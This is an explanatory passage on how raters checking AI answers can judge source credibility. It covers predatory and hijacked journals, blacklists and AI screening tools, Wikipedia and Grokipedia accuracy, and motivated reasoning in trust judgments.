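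For other claims, raters need a way to say that they searched and couldn't tell. If they have to call every source credible or not credible, a developer can't distinguish the sources raters found unreliable from the ones they knew nothing about. With a third option, the developer could send the microbiologist's page to a food scientist instead of training the model to avoid it.

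## Journals that look scholarly and are not

A paper in an academic journal looks like established science, even to readers who don't know the journal. Readers trust journals largely because of *peer review*, in which an editor asks other specialists to point out a paper's mistakes, then uses their comments to decide whether to publish it, ask for changes or reject it.

In *author-paid publishing*, a journal charges authors or their funders for each paper it publishes and usually makes the paper free to read. The journal earns more by accepting more papers, so a dishonest publisher can take the fee and skip peer review.

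*Predatory journals* (Grudniewicz, Moher and Cobey, 2019) describes a woman with breast cancer whose alternative medicine practitioner showed her an article about vitamin infusions. Both thought it gave real grounds for hope. Her son-in-law, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, recognized that the article came from a predatory journal and that probably nobody had checked it.

### What makes a journal predatory

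In 2019, 43 people from ten countries, including researchers, publishers, funders and patients, met in Ottawa to agree on a definition. They decided that predatory journals and publishers put their own interests ahead of scholarship and have some or all of these characteristics:

- false or misleading information, such as a made-up citation score or a misrepresented editorial board;
- departures from best practice, such as having no policy for withdrawing flawed papers;
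- a lack of transparency, for example about fees or contact details;
- aggressive and indiscriminate requests for papers, often in flattering emails to people in the wrong field.

The group left out the quality of peer review, though they knew it was often bad at these journals, because outsiders can't assess it. Many legitimate journals also keep their reviewers' comments private. The group left out intent to deceive because it is hard to prove, and low quality because an honest journal with little money can be low quality too.

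The definition therefore covers how a publisher behaves, while a rater wants to know whether anyone competent checked the paper. In 2015, for example, the large Swiss open access publisher Frontiers Media appeared on a well-known list of suspected predatory publishers kept by Jeffrey Beall, the librarian who coined the term. It was also in the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), which only accepts journals that meet certain standards. *Blacklists and Whitelists To Tackle Predatory Publishing* (Strinzel, Severin and colleagues, 2019) reports that critics had faulted Frontiers' peer review and that the publisher planned to publish its reviewers' reports.

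Under the 2019 definition, the complaint about peer review doesn't count, and publishing the reports would count in Frontiers' favor. Frontiers earns money from author fees, but so do many respected publishers. These facts alone don't make it predatory or show that its reviewing is good. A later definition by a network of science academies, quoted by The Journalist's Resource, uses a spectrum instead of a yes or no answer, ranging from outright fraud to questionable practices at established, reputable outlets.

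### What else can go wrong

Several other kinds of paper can be mistaken for papers in predatory journals, or have similar problems.

| Source | What happens | What a rater can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Predatory journal | The publisher takes a fee without doing the promised checks | The paper is probably unreviewed, but may still be right |
| Hijacked journal | Someone copies a real journal's name onto a fake website | The real journal's reputation is irrelevant |
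| Weak but honest journal | Reviewers read the paper but miss a lot | Somebody checked it, though perhaps not well |
| Preprint | The author posts the paper openly before peer review | It is unreviewed, but nobody claims otherwise |
| Fraudulent paper in a respectable journal | The authors invent results and the reviewers don't notice | The journal's name gives false reassurance |

A hijacked journal is especially hard for a rater to catch because a search for its name brings up praise for the real journal. *A Decade in Hijacked Journals* concludes that no easy-to-use detection tool is available to all researchers.

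Fraudulent papers can come from *paper mills*, businesses that produce fake research and sell authorship. For *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (2026), Scancar, Byrne and colleagues trained a model on 2,202 retracted paper mill papers and used it to look for similar ones among cancer studies published since 1999. Byrne told Lius, in *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time*, that she worries much more about problematic journals that "look okay" and have reputable publishers.

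### A fake cancer paper sent to 304 publishers

John Bohannon, a reporter for *Science*, tested open access publishers in 2013. He wrote a program that produced hundreds of versions of one paper, each claiming that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. All of them had errors that a competent reviewer should have caught. He invented the authors and their African institutions.

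Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) reports that 157 of 304 journals, each from a different publisher, accepted a fake paper and 98 rejected it. Another 20 were still considering it, and 29 seemed to be abandoned. Of the journals that reached a decision, 62% accepted the paper.

Journals that showed signs of peer review were no more likely to reject the paper. According to Chemical Processing, 106 journals visibly did some reviewing, and 70% of them accepted it. This implies that about 56% of the other 149 accepted it, a lower rate perhaps because some editors spotted the problems themselves. Most reviews dealt only with layout, formatting and language. The BMJ (2013) reported that only 36 submissions drew comments that recognized the flaws, and 16 of those were accepted anyway.

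Critics such as the biologist Björn Brembs objected that Bohannon had no comparison group of subscription journals. Bohannon told Retraction Watch that he had considered one, but subscription journals usually take months, and sometimes more than a year, to decide on a submission. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Post Open Access Sting* (2013), he argued that he didn't need a comparison group, just as nobody has to test horses to find out how many zebras have a disease.

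Bohannon's sting tested how many fee-charging open access publishers did the reviewing they promised, and he was right about that. But it can't show that they review less carefully than subscription publishers. It also counted publishers rather than papers, so the share of papers affected could be smaller if the biggest publishers did better. The evidence on that is mixed. *PLOS ONE* and Hindawi's journals rejected the fake paper, but journals from Elsevier, Wolters Kluwer and Sage accepted it.

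Nearly half of the DOAJ's fee-charging publishers failed the test. The DOAJ then removed 114 journals and said it would tighten its criteria, so a listing may be a better sign of credibility today than it was in 2013.

### What the websites look like

*Potential predatory and legitimate biomedical journals* (Shamseer, Moher and colleagues, 2017) compared the websites of 93 journals on Beall's list with those of 99 open access and 100 subscription journals presumed legitimate.

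| Feature | Suspected predatory | Open access | Subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it uses peer review | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Spelling or grammar errors on the homepage | 66% | 6% | 3% |
| Editors whose link to the journal seemed unauthorized | 73% | 2% | 1% |
| Name similar to another journal's | 55% | 17% | 22% |
| Has a retraction policy | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| Median publication fee | $100 | $1,866 | $3,000 |

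A journal's claim to be peer-reviewed doesn't help a rater tell these groups apart. Spelling errors are much more informative, but a rater also has to consider how common predatory journals are. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 unfamiliar journals a model cites are predatory. At the rates in the table, 66 of the predatory journals and 54 of the 900 legitimate open access journals would have spelling errors on their homepages, so only 55% of the journals with errors would be predatory. Unauthorized editors are better evidence. By the same calculation, 80% of the journals that have them would be predatory.

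These percentages probably exaggerate how well the features identify predatory journals. Beall considered the quality of a journal's website when making his list, so journals with bad websites were more likely to be in the predatory group. The data are also from 2014 and 2015, and *Journal indexation and predatory publishing* warns that generative AI has since made polished journal sites easy to produce.

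Checking these features takes more skill than one might expect. In Shamseer and colleagues' study, a second researcher audited a tenth of the first assessor's work, and the two disagreed at least once on 34 of the 56 items. Experienced assessors then verified every journal.

### Ninety-three checklists and ten blacklists

*Checklists to detect potential predatory biomedical journals* (Cukier, Helal and colleagues, 2020) found 93 checklists, with between 3 and 64 items each. Only three met the paper's standard for being evidence-based, and one of the 93 had appeared in a potentially predatory journal. Nearly all the checklists left users to decide how many warning signs made a journal predatory, and fewer than half included questions about the articles the journal had already published.

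Looking a journal up on a list is quicker, but the lists have errors and large gaps. Strinzel and colleagues compared two whitelists of approved journals with two blacklists of suspect ones, Beall's, which an anonymous academic now maintains, and one sold by the company Cabells. Only 234 of the 1,404 journals on Beall's list were also among the 10,671 on Cabells' blacklist, partly because Beall often listed a whole publisher instead of its journals.

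Seventy-two journals were on both a blacklist and a whitelist. *Correction for Strinzel et al.* (2022) explains that 11 of these, including the *Journal of Baltic Science Education*, had been on Cabells' blacklist by mistake. The researchers couldn't repeat the study with newer data because Cabells' price had gone up tenfold.

The blacklists also aren't independent of each other. Kakamad, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten blacklists in *Predatory publishing lists* and found that four were based mainly on Beall's list. Six had no stated update schedule, and most lacked a clear explanation of how a journal could be removed. Some of these researchers belong to the organization that runs one of the ten lists.

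Of the 40 criteria for the DOAJ's whitelist, 31 can be checked from a single source without judgment. This makes them practical to apply but also easier for a bad journal to meet. Across the four lists, most of the criteria about peer review required subjective judgment.

### Screening 15,000 journals with AI

In 2025, the computer scientist Daniel Acuña and his colleagues tried to speed up this work with machine learning. Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect ‘predatory’ journals* reports that they trained a model on 12,869 journals in the DOAJ and 2,536 that the DOAJ had removed for questionable practices. The model used information about the journals' websites and authors, such as how often the authors cited themselves. The team then ran it on 15,191 other open access journals and estimated how often it was right.

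| | Questionable journals | Legitimate journals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,092 | 345 |
| Not flagged | About 1,780 | About 11,970 |

About 24% of the journals the model flagged were legitimate. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of all legitimate journals that it flagged, was only about 3%. It missed 62% of the questionable journals. A journal it hadn't flagged still had a 13% chance of being questionable, compared with 19% for the whole set, so the absence of a flag should reassure a rater only slightly.

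Users can adjust the model to raise fewer false alarms, but it then misses more problem journals, according to Enssib's *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle aider à détecter les revues aux pratiques discutables*. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (2025), Acuña says that human professionals should do the final analysis.

### Why researchers publish in these journals

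Grudniewicz and colleagues cite a study of 46,000 researchers in Italy, about 5% of whom had published in predatory journals. Some authors are fooled, but others know what they are paying for and want another publication on their CV. Byrne told Lius that it is "a bit patronizing" to see all of these authors as victims. She added that some can't afford the fees at mainstream journals, so questionable journals can contain good papers.

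A paper in a predatory journal is best treated as unreviewed, but not necessarily false. It may also be plagiarized, in which case it adds no new evidence. *What is wrong with MDPI* (2024) cites a finding that 68% of papers in predatory nursing journals were plagiarized.

### Retracted papers and papers that should be

A journal *retracts* a paper by formally withdrawing it, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. The paper normally stays online with a notice. Copies on other websites may not have the notice, so a rater who reads a PDF on the author's homepage can easily miss it. A rater can check for a retraction in about a minute by searching for the title and the word "retracted", or by looking at the journal's own page.

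The absence of a retraction is least informative at the worst journals, because few of them have a policy for withdrawing papers. During the sting, Bohannon told the editor of one journal that the paper it had accepted was fatally flawed and should be retracted, but the editor replied that a correction would be enough.

Bad papers can also reach an AI model's answer through reviews in good journals. *SPI-Hub™* mentions a 2019 study that found more than 150 systematic reviews and meta-analyses using content from a publisher the US Federal Trade Commission had taken legal action against. If a model cites one of those reviews, a rater who checks only the review's journal will find nothing wrong.

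### Checking one unfamiliar journal

Suppose an answer says that cooked rice keeps for ten days and cites a paper in the *International Journal of Domestic Food Science*, a journal invented for this example. A rater without scientific training could check the citation as follows (times are rough estimates).

1. Search for the paper's title and "retracted" (1 minute). Nothing comes up.
2. Look up the journal in the DOAJ and compare web addresses, in case the site is a hijacked copy (2 minutes). The DOAJ doesn't list the journal.
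3. Read what the journal says about itself (2 minutes). It says that the DOAJ lists it, which is false.
4. Search for three of its editors and see whether their university pages mention the journal (5 minutes). One professor lists four editorial posts, but not this one. The other two people don't seem to exist.
5. Skim the latest issue (1 minute). It has papers on rice, brain surgery and bridge design.
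6. Look for other evidence on the claim (3 minutes). Food safety agencies recommend far less than ten days.

The full check takes 14 minutes, about as long as Lv and colleagues' raters spent comparing two whole reports. The rater could reasonably stop after the third step, because a false claim to be indexed is strong evidence against a journal. Starting with the sixth step would be even quicker here, since official advice on storing rice is easy to find. The journal's credibility matters more when the paper is the only evidence for a claim.

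### Journals from poorer countries

In Shamseer and colleagues' study, 75% of the suspected predatory journals that gave an address were in low-income or lower-middle-income countries, compared with 20% of the open access journals and none of the subscription journals. The researchers warn that this doesn't make journals from those countries predatory. Small or new journals can look suspicious because they lack money, and Beall's critics said his list confused such journals with predatory ones.

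Errors on the homepage may come from translation, and a journal may use a Gmail address because it's free. Shamseer and colleagues treat a fee under $150 as suspicious, but an honest journal whose authors have little funding might charge that little. New journals have to operate for a year before they can apply to the DOAJ.

A search that finds nothing about an author or institution may mean little, so raters shouldn't treat it as a warning sign. Bohannon gave his fake authors African names and institutions partly so that editors wouldn't be suspicious if a search found nothing, since real African scientists often have little or no presence on Google.

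The Ottawa group agreed that the burden of proof should be on the journal. That makes sense for authors, who can submit elsewhere if they have doubts. But a rater who applied the same rule to published papers would reject many sound ones just because their journals are obscure.

Raters can avoid much of this unfairness by looking for lies instead of signs of poverty. Invented editors, false claims about indexing and a name copied from another journal are evidence of dishonesty in any country. Suppose a small veterinary society in Malawi publishes a journal with a plain website, a Gmail address and some spelling mistakes, but its editors are real and their universities confirm their roles. Nothing there suggests the journal is predatory, and it may be the best source on a cattle disease in the region.

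## Wikipedia as a source and as a way to check sources

Wikipedia has no formal peer review, and anyone can edit most of its articles. Yet professional fact checkers often open it early when they investigate a website, and AI systems cite it frequently. How much a rater should trust it depends on what they use it for.

A Wikipedia article can be evidence for a claim, as when an AI model's answer gives a date and links to the article containing it. The rater then depends on the article being right about that date. An article can also lead the rater to other sources. A mistake in its text then does little harm, provided that the rater opens the reference before believing the claim. Finally, a rater can use an article to find out who is behind a website, when the alternative is often the site's own "About" page.

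Suppose Wikipedia had an article on the Home Food Safety Institute, the invented organization with the wrong storage times for rice. Suppose also that the article correctly said a maker of food boxes runs the Institute, but gave the wrong founding year. It would still be very useful to a rater checking the rice table, though it would be bad evidence for an answer about when the Institute was founded.

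Many small websites have no Wikipedia article. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, editors shouldn't write about a subject unless reliable, independent sources have covered it. A missing article is therefore no evidence that a site is unreliable.

### The comparison with Britannica

The best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy appeared in the journal *Nature* in December 2005. The journal's news staff chose 50 science subjects, took the entries on each from the Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica websites, and sent each pair to a specialist without saying which entry came from which site. The specialists returned 42 usable reviews.

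| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, omissions and misleading statements | 162 | 123 |
| Average per article | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Serious errors, such as misunderstood concepts | 4 | 4 |
| Errors in the worst article, on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev | 19 | 8 |

*Nature* concluded that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica. In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), Encyclopædia Britannica objected that Wikipedia had a third more errors, which isn't close, and demanded a retraction. It also criticized the method, saying that one reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids and another got a text spliced together from two articles. Some entries came from Britannica's yearbook or its student edition. *Nature* hadn't checked the reviewers' criticisms, and one of the "errors" was a correct spelling of the Italian town of Crotone.

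In its reply, *Nature* (2006) refused to retract. It admitted that it hadn't checked the reviewers' criticisms, but argued that this applied equally to both encyclopedias because the reviewers didn't know which was which. It had used excerpts from both, and Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the points.

*Nature*'s reply is convincing about reviewers' mistakes. If 40% of the criticisms of each encyclopedia were wrong, the totals would fall to about 97 for Wikipedia and 74 for Britannica, and Wikipedia would still have about a third more. The reply is less convincing about excerpts, which can make an encyclopedia seem to have left things out, because *Nature* didn't say how many excerpts came from each encyclopedia.

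The gap between the two encyclopedias' average errors per article is more informative than the averages themselves. Reagle, in *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, found that subjects with many errors in one encyclopedia tended to have many in the other (r = 0.574), possibly because some subjects are harder to write about or some reviewers were stricter. *Nature*'s test covered only science, and both encyclopedias have changed a great deal since 2005.

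### Accuracy by field and language

In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions within English Wikipedia. They sampled 700 facts from a November 2024 copy, and their AI system flagged 44 that seemed to conflict with something elsewhere on the site. People confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sampled facts, with an uncertainty range of 1.6% to 5.0%.

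This isn't an error rate, because when two statements conflict, at least one is wrong, but it may not be the one in the sample. But the system can miss contradictions, and many errors don't contradict anything else on Wikipedia. Some of the contradictions are minor. In a larger collection the team built, nearly a quarter involved numbers that differed by one, often years.

History had the highest rate of contradictions, at 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. These rates are rough at best, because the whole sample had only 23 confirmed cases.

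In medicine, Wikipedia's omissions can matter more than its errors. *Wikipedia: A Key Tool for Global Public Health Promotion* describes a study in which Wikipedia had answers to 40% of a set of questions about drugs, compared with 82.5% for a professional reference. It made few factual errors, but often omitted doses and interactions. *Situating Wikipedia as a health information resource in various contexts* reports that Wikipedia was accurate but incomplete on surgery, and variable on drugs. A rater therefore can't conclude that a model invented a side effect just because Wikipedia doesn't mention it.

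Findings about the English Wikipedia don't carry over to other language editions. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out that volunteers write and update each edition independently, so their tables can disagree. Small editions are also easier for a few people to dominate. The Croatian edition, where fewer than two dozen people made more than 100 edits a month in 2014, drew international attention between 2013 and 2021 for promoting nationalist views.

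### Why some articles are better than others

In the essay *Wikipedia is not a reliable source*, Wikipedia's editors write that articles are "only as good as the editors who have been editing them". Hundreds of people may watch a popular article for bad changes, while an error in an obscure one can last for years. *Adding evidence of the effects of treatments into relevant Wikipedia pages* lists the main defenses: watchlists that notify editors of changes, automated scripts, filters on some pages, and protection that restricts who can edit controversial ones.

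The essay warns that contentious subjects, current news and biographies of living people are especially vulnerable to bad edits. But *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) cites research in which articles on contentious topics tended to improve when their editors were more politically polarized, presumably because opponents catch each other's mistakes. A heavily disputed article could therefore be good most of the time but badly wrong for short periods.

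Wikipedia editors must cite a reliable published source for every quotation and for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. Anyone may remove a statement that lacks a required citation. A rater can quickly spot a surprising claim that has no reference and so doesn't meet Wikipedia's own standard. If there is a reference, the claim meets the standard only if the source supports it.

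### Wikipedia's rules about sources

Wikipedia's editors may not cite one Wikipedia article as the source for another. The verifiability policy also rules out sites that copy Wikipedia and publications that rely on it. Editors should instead confirm that an article's references support its content, "then use them directly".

This rule is mainly meant to stop Wikipedia articles from supporting each other in a circle, though people sometimes quote it as proof that even Wikipedia doesn't trust itself. The essay explicitly leaves aside whether ordinary readers should use the site. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) argues that critics overlook how easily readers can correct Wikipedia and trace where its content came from. Traditional sources have errors too. For 50 years, doctors cited a "Dr. O. Uplavici", who never existed. The name came from the Czech title of an 1887 article about dysentery,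 which the journal had printed without its author's name.

Under the policy, editors might also accept the retired food microbiologist's website. They generally reject personal websites, but they may accept one by an established expert if independent publishers have already published that person's work in the field.

Wikipedia editors keep a list of past verdicts on outlets that come up repeatedly, called *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. They rate a source as generally reliable, marginally reliable or generally unreliable, or "deprecate" it, which prohibits most uses. Some sources are also on a blacklist meant for spam. The perennial sources list covered only 880 domains in late 2025.

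Critics say the list is politically biased. When editors banned most uses of the *Daily Mail* in 2017, an editorial in *The Times* of London attributed the decision more to "dislike of the Daily Mail's opinions" than to concern for accuracy. In 2024, editors rated the Anti-Defamation League generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, though not on most other subjects, and more than 40 Jewish organizations objected. Editors also rate *The Nation*, on the left, as generally reliable and *The Federalist*, on the right, as generally unreliable.

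But editors also reject left-wing outlets such as Daily Kos and Occupy Democrats, and accept the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph*. One side's outlets might make more mistakes, so counting outlets on each side can't show whether the ratings are biased. Testing for bias would require fact-checking a fair sample of stories from each outlet. Until someone does this, the public discussions behind the ratings are more useful to a rater than the ratings, because the discussions often include specific examples of errors.

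### How readers judge Wikipedia

Readers usually don't know who wrote a Wikipedia article. In a 2010 experiment, the Dutch psychologists Teun Lucassen and Jan Maarten Schraagen found that lay readers judged articles mainly by their text, references and images. In a second experiment, published in 2011, they varied the accuracy of articles and showed them to experts and novices in the subject. Accuracy strongly affected the experts' trust but barely changed the novices'. Even so, most people in both groups trusted the articles, including the inaccurate ones.

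Lucassen and Schraagen described three ways people judge credibility. People who know the subject can judge the content, people with general information skills can judge surface features such as references, and people who have used a source before can rely on that experience. A rater outside their own field can use only the last two, and Wikipedia's uniform layout makes a bad article look much like a good one.

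Many teachers tell students not to use Wikipedia. Alison Head and Michael Eisenberg surveyed students at six US colleges and reported in 2010 that about half used it frequently for coursework even if an instructor advised against it. The survey can't show how many would have used it without the advice. A blanket warning discourages the safest uses, which are finding references and looking up an unfamiliar organization.

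### How often AI systems cite Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Wikipedia accounted for about 12% of citations in Google's AI Mode in autumn 2025, more than any other site, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Its share varies between AI systems. Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking AI citations, found in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* that ChatGPT was relatively unlikely to cite Wikipedia.

Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, which launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. It is still a minor source, with 356,200 AI citations to Wikipedia's 24.9 million in the March 2026 Ahrefs counts reported by Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026). But AI systems may cite it where raters are least able to judge it. Dataconomy reports that in tests by the *Guardian*, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on more obscure subjects but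 not on those where Grokipedia's errors were widely known. One answer repeated claims about the historian Richard Evans that the newspaper had already debunked.

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of Grokipedia's articles at launch with Wikipedia's. About 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles and 0.6% of Wikipedia's cited at least one source on Wikipedia's blacklist. Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's own list favors Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time for a branch of the Wikimedia organization. However, a separate set of domain quality scores gave the same overall result.

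Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked the Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles about himself. He counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article and none in Wikipedia's 700-word article (Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*). A separate Grokipedia article confused him with a baseball player of the same name. He still thought Grokipedia had found details and context that Wikipedia often lacks.

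Errors like these make Grokipedia risky for finding out who is behind a source. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, the misinformation researcher Renée DiResta writes that Grokipedia's original entry on her falsely claimed that her team had censored 22 million tweets. Corrections can also stall. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) found that the site had stopped processing suggested changes without announcing it. Updates resumed in late September.

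### When every check leads back to one article

In July 2008, Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. As a private joke, he added that people also called it the "Brazilian aardvark". He cited no source, but nobody removed the name. British newspapers, including the *Independent*, used it, and it later appeared in books from two university presses. Wikipedia's article eventually cited one of the newspaper stories as evidence for the name. Editors removed it only in 2014, after the *New Yorker* exposed the joke.

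A reader who saw the name in a newspaper in 2012 and looked it up on Wikipedia would have found it confirmed, possibly with a link to another newspaper. In Goldman's terms, the second source added no evidence, because it would have repeated the name whether or not the name was real.

Language models can extend this loop. Developers train models on Wikipedia, so a model may learn an error there and then cite a website that copied the error. A rater who checks the claim on Wikipedia finds the original error, and one who asks another chatbot may get the same error from a model trained on the same article. The aardvark case predates today's models and is evidence only of the loop between Wikipedia and publishers.

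Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Others copied Wikipedia without the notice. The article on an Indian power station even repeated Wikipedia's typing error, "Commissioned on 1996". Only about 1 in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations linked to Wikipedia or its sister sites, so readers can rarely tell from its reference lists that an article came from Wikipedia. Tests of AI models can also inherit Wikipedia's errors. Semnani and colleagues found that 4.0% of the examples in AmbigQA, a question-answering test based on Wikipedia, conflicted with something else on the site.

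A rater can sometimes compare dates to rule out that a source copied a claim from Wikipedia. Every Wikipedia article has a public edit history, which shows when a claim first appeared. A source published before that date can't have copied the claim from the article. A later source counts as independent only if it gives evidence of its own, such as a document or an interview. Nobody could have found an earlier online source for the "Brazilian aardvark", because the phrase didn't appear online before Breves's edit.

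## Political loyalty and trust in sources

Two raters can follow the same instructions and still disagree about a source because of their politics. One of them may be reaching the verdict they want, which psychologists call *motivated reasoning*. For example, a rater who dislikes gun laws might search for flaws in a study that found gun laws save lives, but accept an equally good study with the opposite result. Both raters may also be judging honestly from different starting beliefs. Someone who has reason to think a claim is false also has some reason to doubt a source that makes it.

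A developer would want to know whether raters misjudge a source because of motivated reasoning or because they are honestly mistaken. Paying raters for accuracy might reduce motivated reasoning, but raters who are honestly mistaken need better evidence.

### The same scientist with a different conclusion

Hovland and Weiss gave students the same article attributed to different sources. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, instead kept the scientist the same and changed his conclusion.

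They surveyed about 1,500 American adults and compared people with two sets of values. *Hierarchical individualists* respect traditional authority and want the government to leave people alone. *Egalitarian communitarians* want more equality and more collective responsibility. Kahan argues in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* that people share values with the groups they belong to, and that political outlook is a decent proxy for those ties. He doesn't think many people define themselves by ideology.

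Participants imagined that a friend was thinking of reading a book by a scientist. They saw his photograph, an impressive CV with a doctorate and a post at leading universities, and an excerpt from the book. In the excerpt, he said either that climate change was a serious and well-established risk or that the evidence was too uncertain to tell. Participants then said whether they agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. They did the same for two other scientists, one writing about nuclear waste and one about laws that let people carry concealed handguns.

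Egalitarian communitarians were 72 percentage points more likely than hierarchical individualists to consider the climate scientist an expert when he called the risk high, and 54 points less likely when he called it uncertain. The gaps were about 60 points for handguns and 20 to 31 points for nuclear waste. These are model estimates for people whose values are moderately far from average, so the gaps between typical Americans would be smaller.

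The effect is very large, and nothing in the CV could explain it. But Kahan and colleagues' participants already had opinions about climate change, which could explain the effect even if no participant wanted to reach a particular verdict.

### How two unbiased readers come to trust different sources

Suppose that a source is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or poor, meaning right 50% of the time. It has to say whether a claim is true or false, and it says the claim is true. If a reader had given the claim a probability of $p$, Bayes' rule says that the reader should now think the source is good with probability

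$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{0.9p + 0.1(1-p)}{0.9p + 0.1(1-p) + 0.5}$$

A good source would make the claim either because it is true and the source is right, or because it is false and the source is wrong. A poor source would make it half the time, whether or not it is true. For a reader who gave the claim a 20% chance of being true, a good source would make it with probability 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, so the probability that the source is good is 0.26/(0.26 + 0.50), or 0.34. For a reader who gave the claim an 80% chance, that probability is 0.74/(0.74 + 0.50), or 0.60.

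The table also shows what happens if the source makes three unrelated claims that the reader finds equally plausible or implausible, and the reader never learns whether they are true.

| Initial belief in the claim | Source is good, after one claim | Source is good, after three claims | Belief in the first claim after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 12% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
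| 80% | 60% | 76% | 90% |

The skeptic and the believer use the same rule, and both move toward a claim when the source makes it, so neither is biased. Yet after three claims they disagree sharply about the source. If the source is good, the skeptic is moving toward wrongly rejecting it, so honest reasoning doesn't guarantee an accurate judgment.

The skeptic should end up giving the claim a 37% probability, but it is easy to count the same doubt twice. Someone who first marks the source down to 34% for saying something implausible, and then treats the claim as coming from a source that bad, arrives at only 30%. A rater makes a similar mistake by marking an answer down for an implausible claim and again for citing a bad source, if the claim is the only reason to think the source is bad.

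Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this kind of problem affects two standard experimental designs. In *outcome switching*, people see the same methods with a conclusion that either suits their politics or doesn't. In *party cues*, they see the same information endorsed by either their own party or the other one. Both designs change more than what people want to believe, because a different conclusion may also be more or less plausible to them, and a different endorser may have seemed more or less reliable in the past. Kahan's experiment closely resembles outcome switching, because the scientist's credentials stayed the same while his conclusion changed.

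In 2019, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath similarly argued that people who sincerely want to be accurate about climate change can still disagree about which evidence is credible, and that most studies can't distinguish this from motivated reasoning. The beliefs people start with may themselves come from earlier motivated reasoning, which a single experiment can't reveal either.

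### Tests that tell the two accounts apart

In the table, a reader who gives the claim a 50% chance of being true learns nothing about the source. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, based an experiment on this. About 1,000 Americans answered nine numerical questions on political topics such as crime, refugees and gun laws, giving the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message either that the true answer was higher than their guess or that it was lower. The message came at random from "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and they estimated the probability that it came from True News.

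Thaler's model adds one term to Bayes' rule:

$$\text{log odds after} = \text{log odds before} + \text{evidence} + \varphi \times \text{motive}$$

Here the odds refer to the chance that the source is True News, and the motive is how much more the person would like the message to be true than false. An unbiased person gives the motive no weight ($\varphi = 0$). Each person's guess splits the possibilities in half, so the evidence term is zero, and any consistent preference for one kind of message must come from something other than the evidence.

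On average, people thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among strong partisans, and it appeared again when Thaler repeated the experiment a year later. Ratings of messages on neutral topics fell in between. Participants trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true ones that corrected them. Thaler found that misreported guesses and misunderstandings about the two sources were unlikely to explain the results.

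This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, but 9 points is much less than Kahan's gaps. In the worked case above, two unbiased readers would differ by 9 points if they put the claim's probability at 39% and 61%. The experiments differ too much to subtract one figure from the other. Thaler's sources also had no names or histories, so the experiment can't show how much of the distrust of a real newspaper is motivated.

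Another test is to pay people for being right, since an honest belief shouldn't change just because money depends on it. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) offered Americans money for correctly judging political headlines. Partisan bias fell by about 30%, mostly because people became more willing to believe true headlines that suited the other party. This suggests that some of the original bias was motivated, or that people had been saying what suited their side without quite believing it. But money also makes people think harder, which can correct honest mistakes, so this test separates motivated bias from honest mistakes less clearly than Thaler's does.

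A third sign would be people moving away from a claim when they hear evidence for it. Neither reader in the table does this. Van der Linden (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, says that Kahan's theory predicts that telling people about a scientific consensus will polarize them further, and that this prediction has largely failed. Van der Linden was defending his own work against Kahan. The newsletter *The Fairest Test* describes an experiment with counterarguments tailored to each person's views. Mild counterarguments made people less certain, while vitriolic ones strengthened their original attitudes. That reaction could be partly rational, since someone who is abusive may not judge evidence carefully.

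Hiring more capable raters may not solve the problem. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) found that people with higher cognitive ability were better at telling true news from false, even when the correct answer contradicted their own position. On some topics, though, people with higher ability showed more motivated judgment, and there was more motivated judgment on complex topics than on simple ones. This is a problem for developers because raters are most likely to need a source's help on complex topics. The paper also found that overconfident people responded less to new information.

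### How much the outlet's name matters

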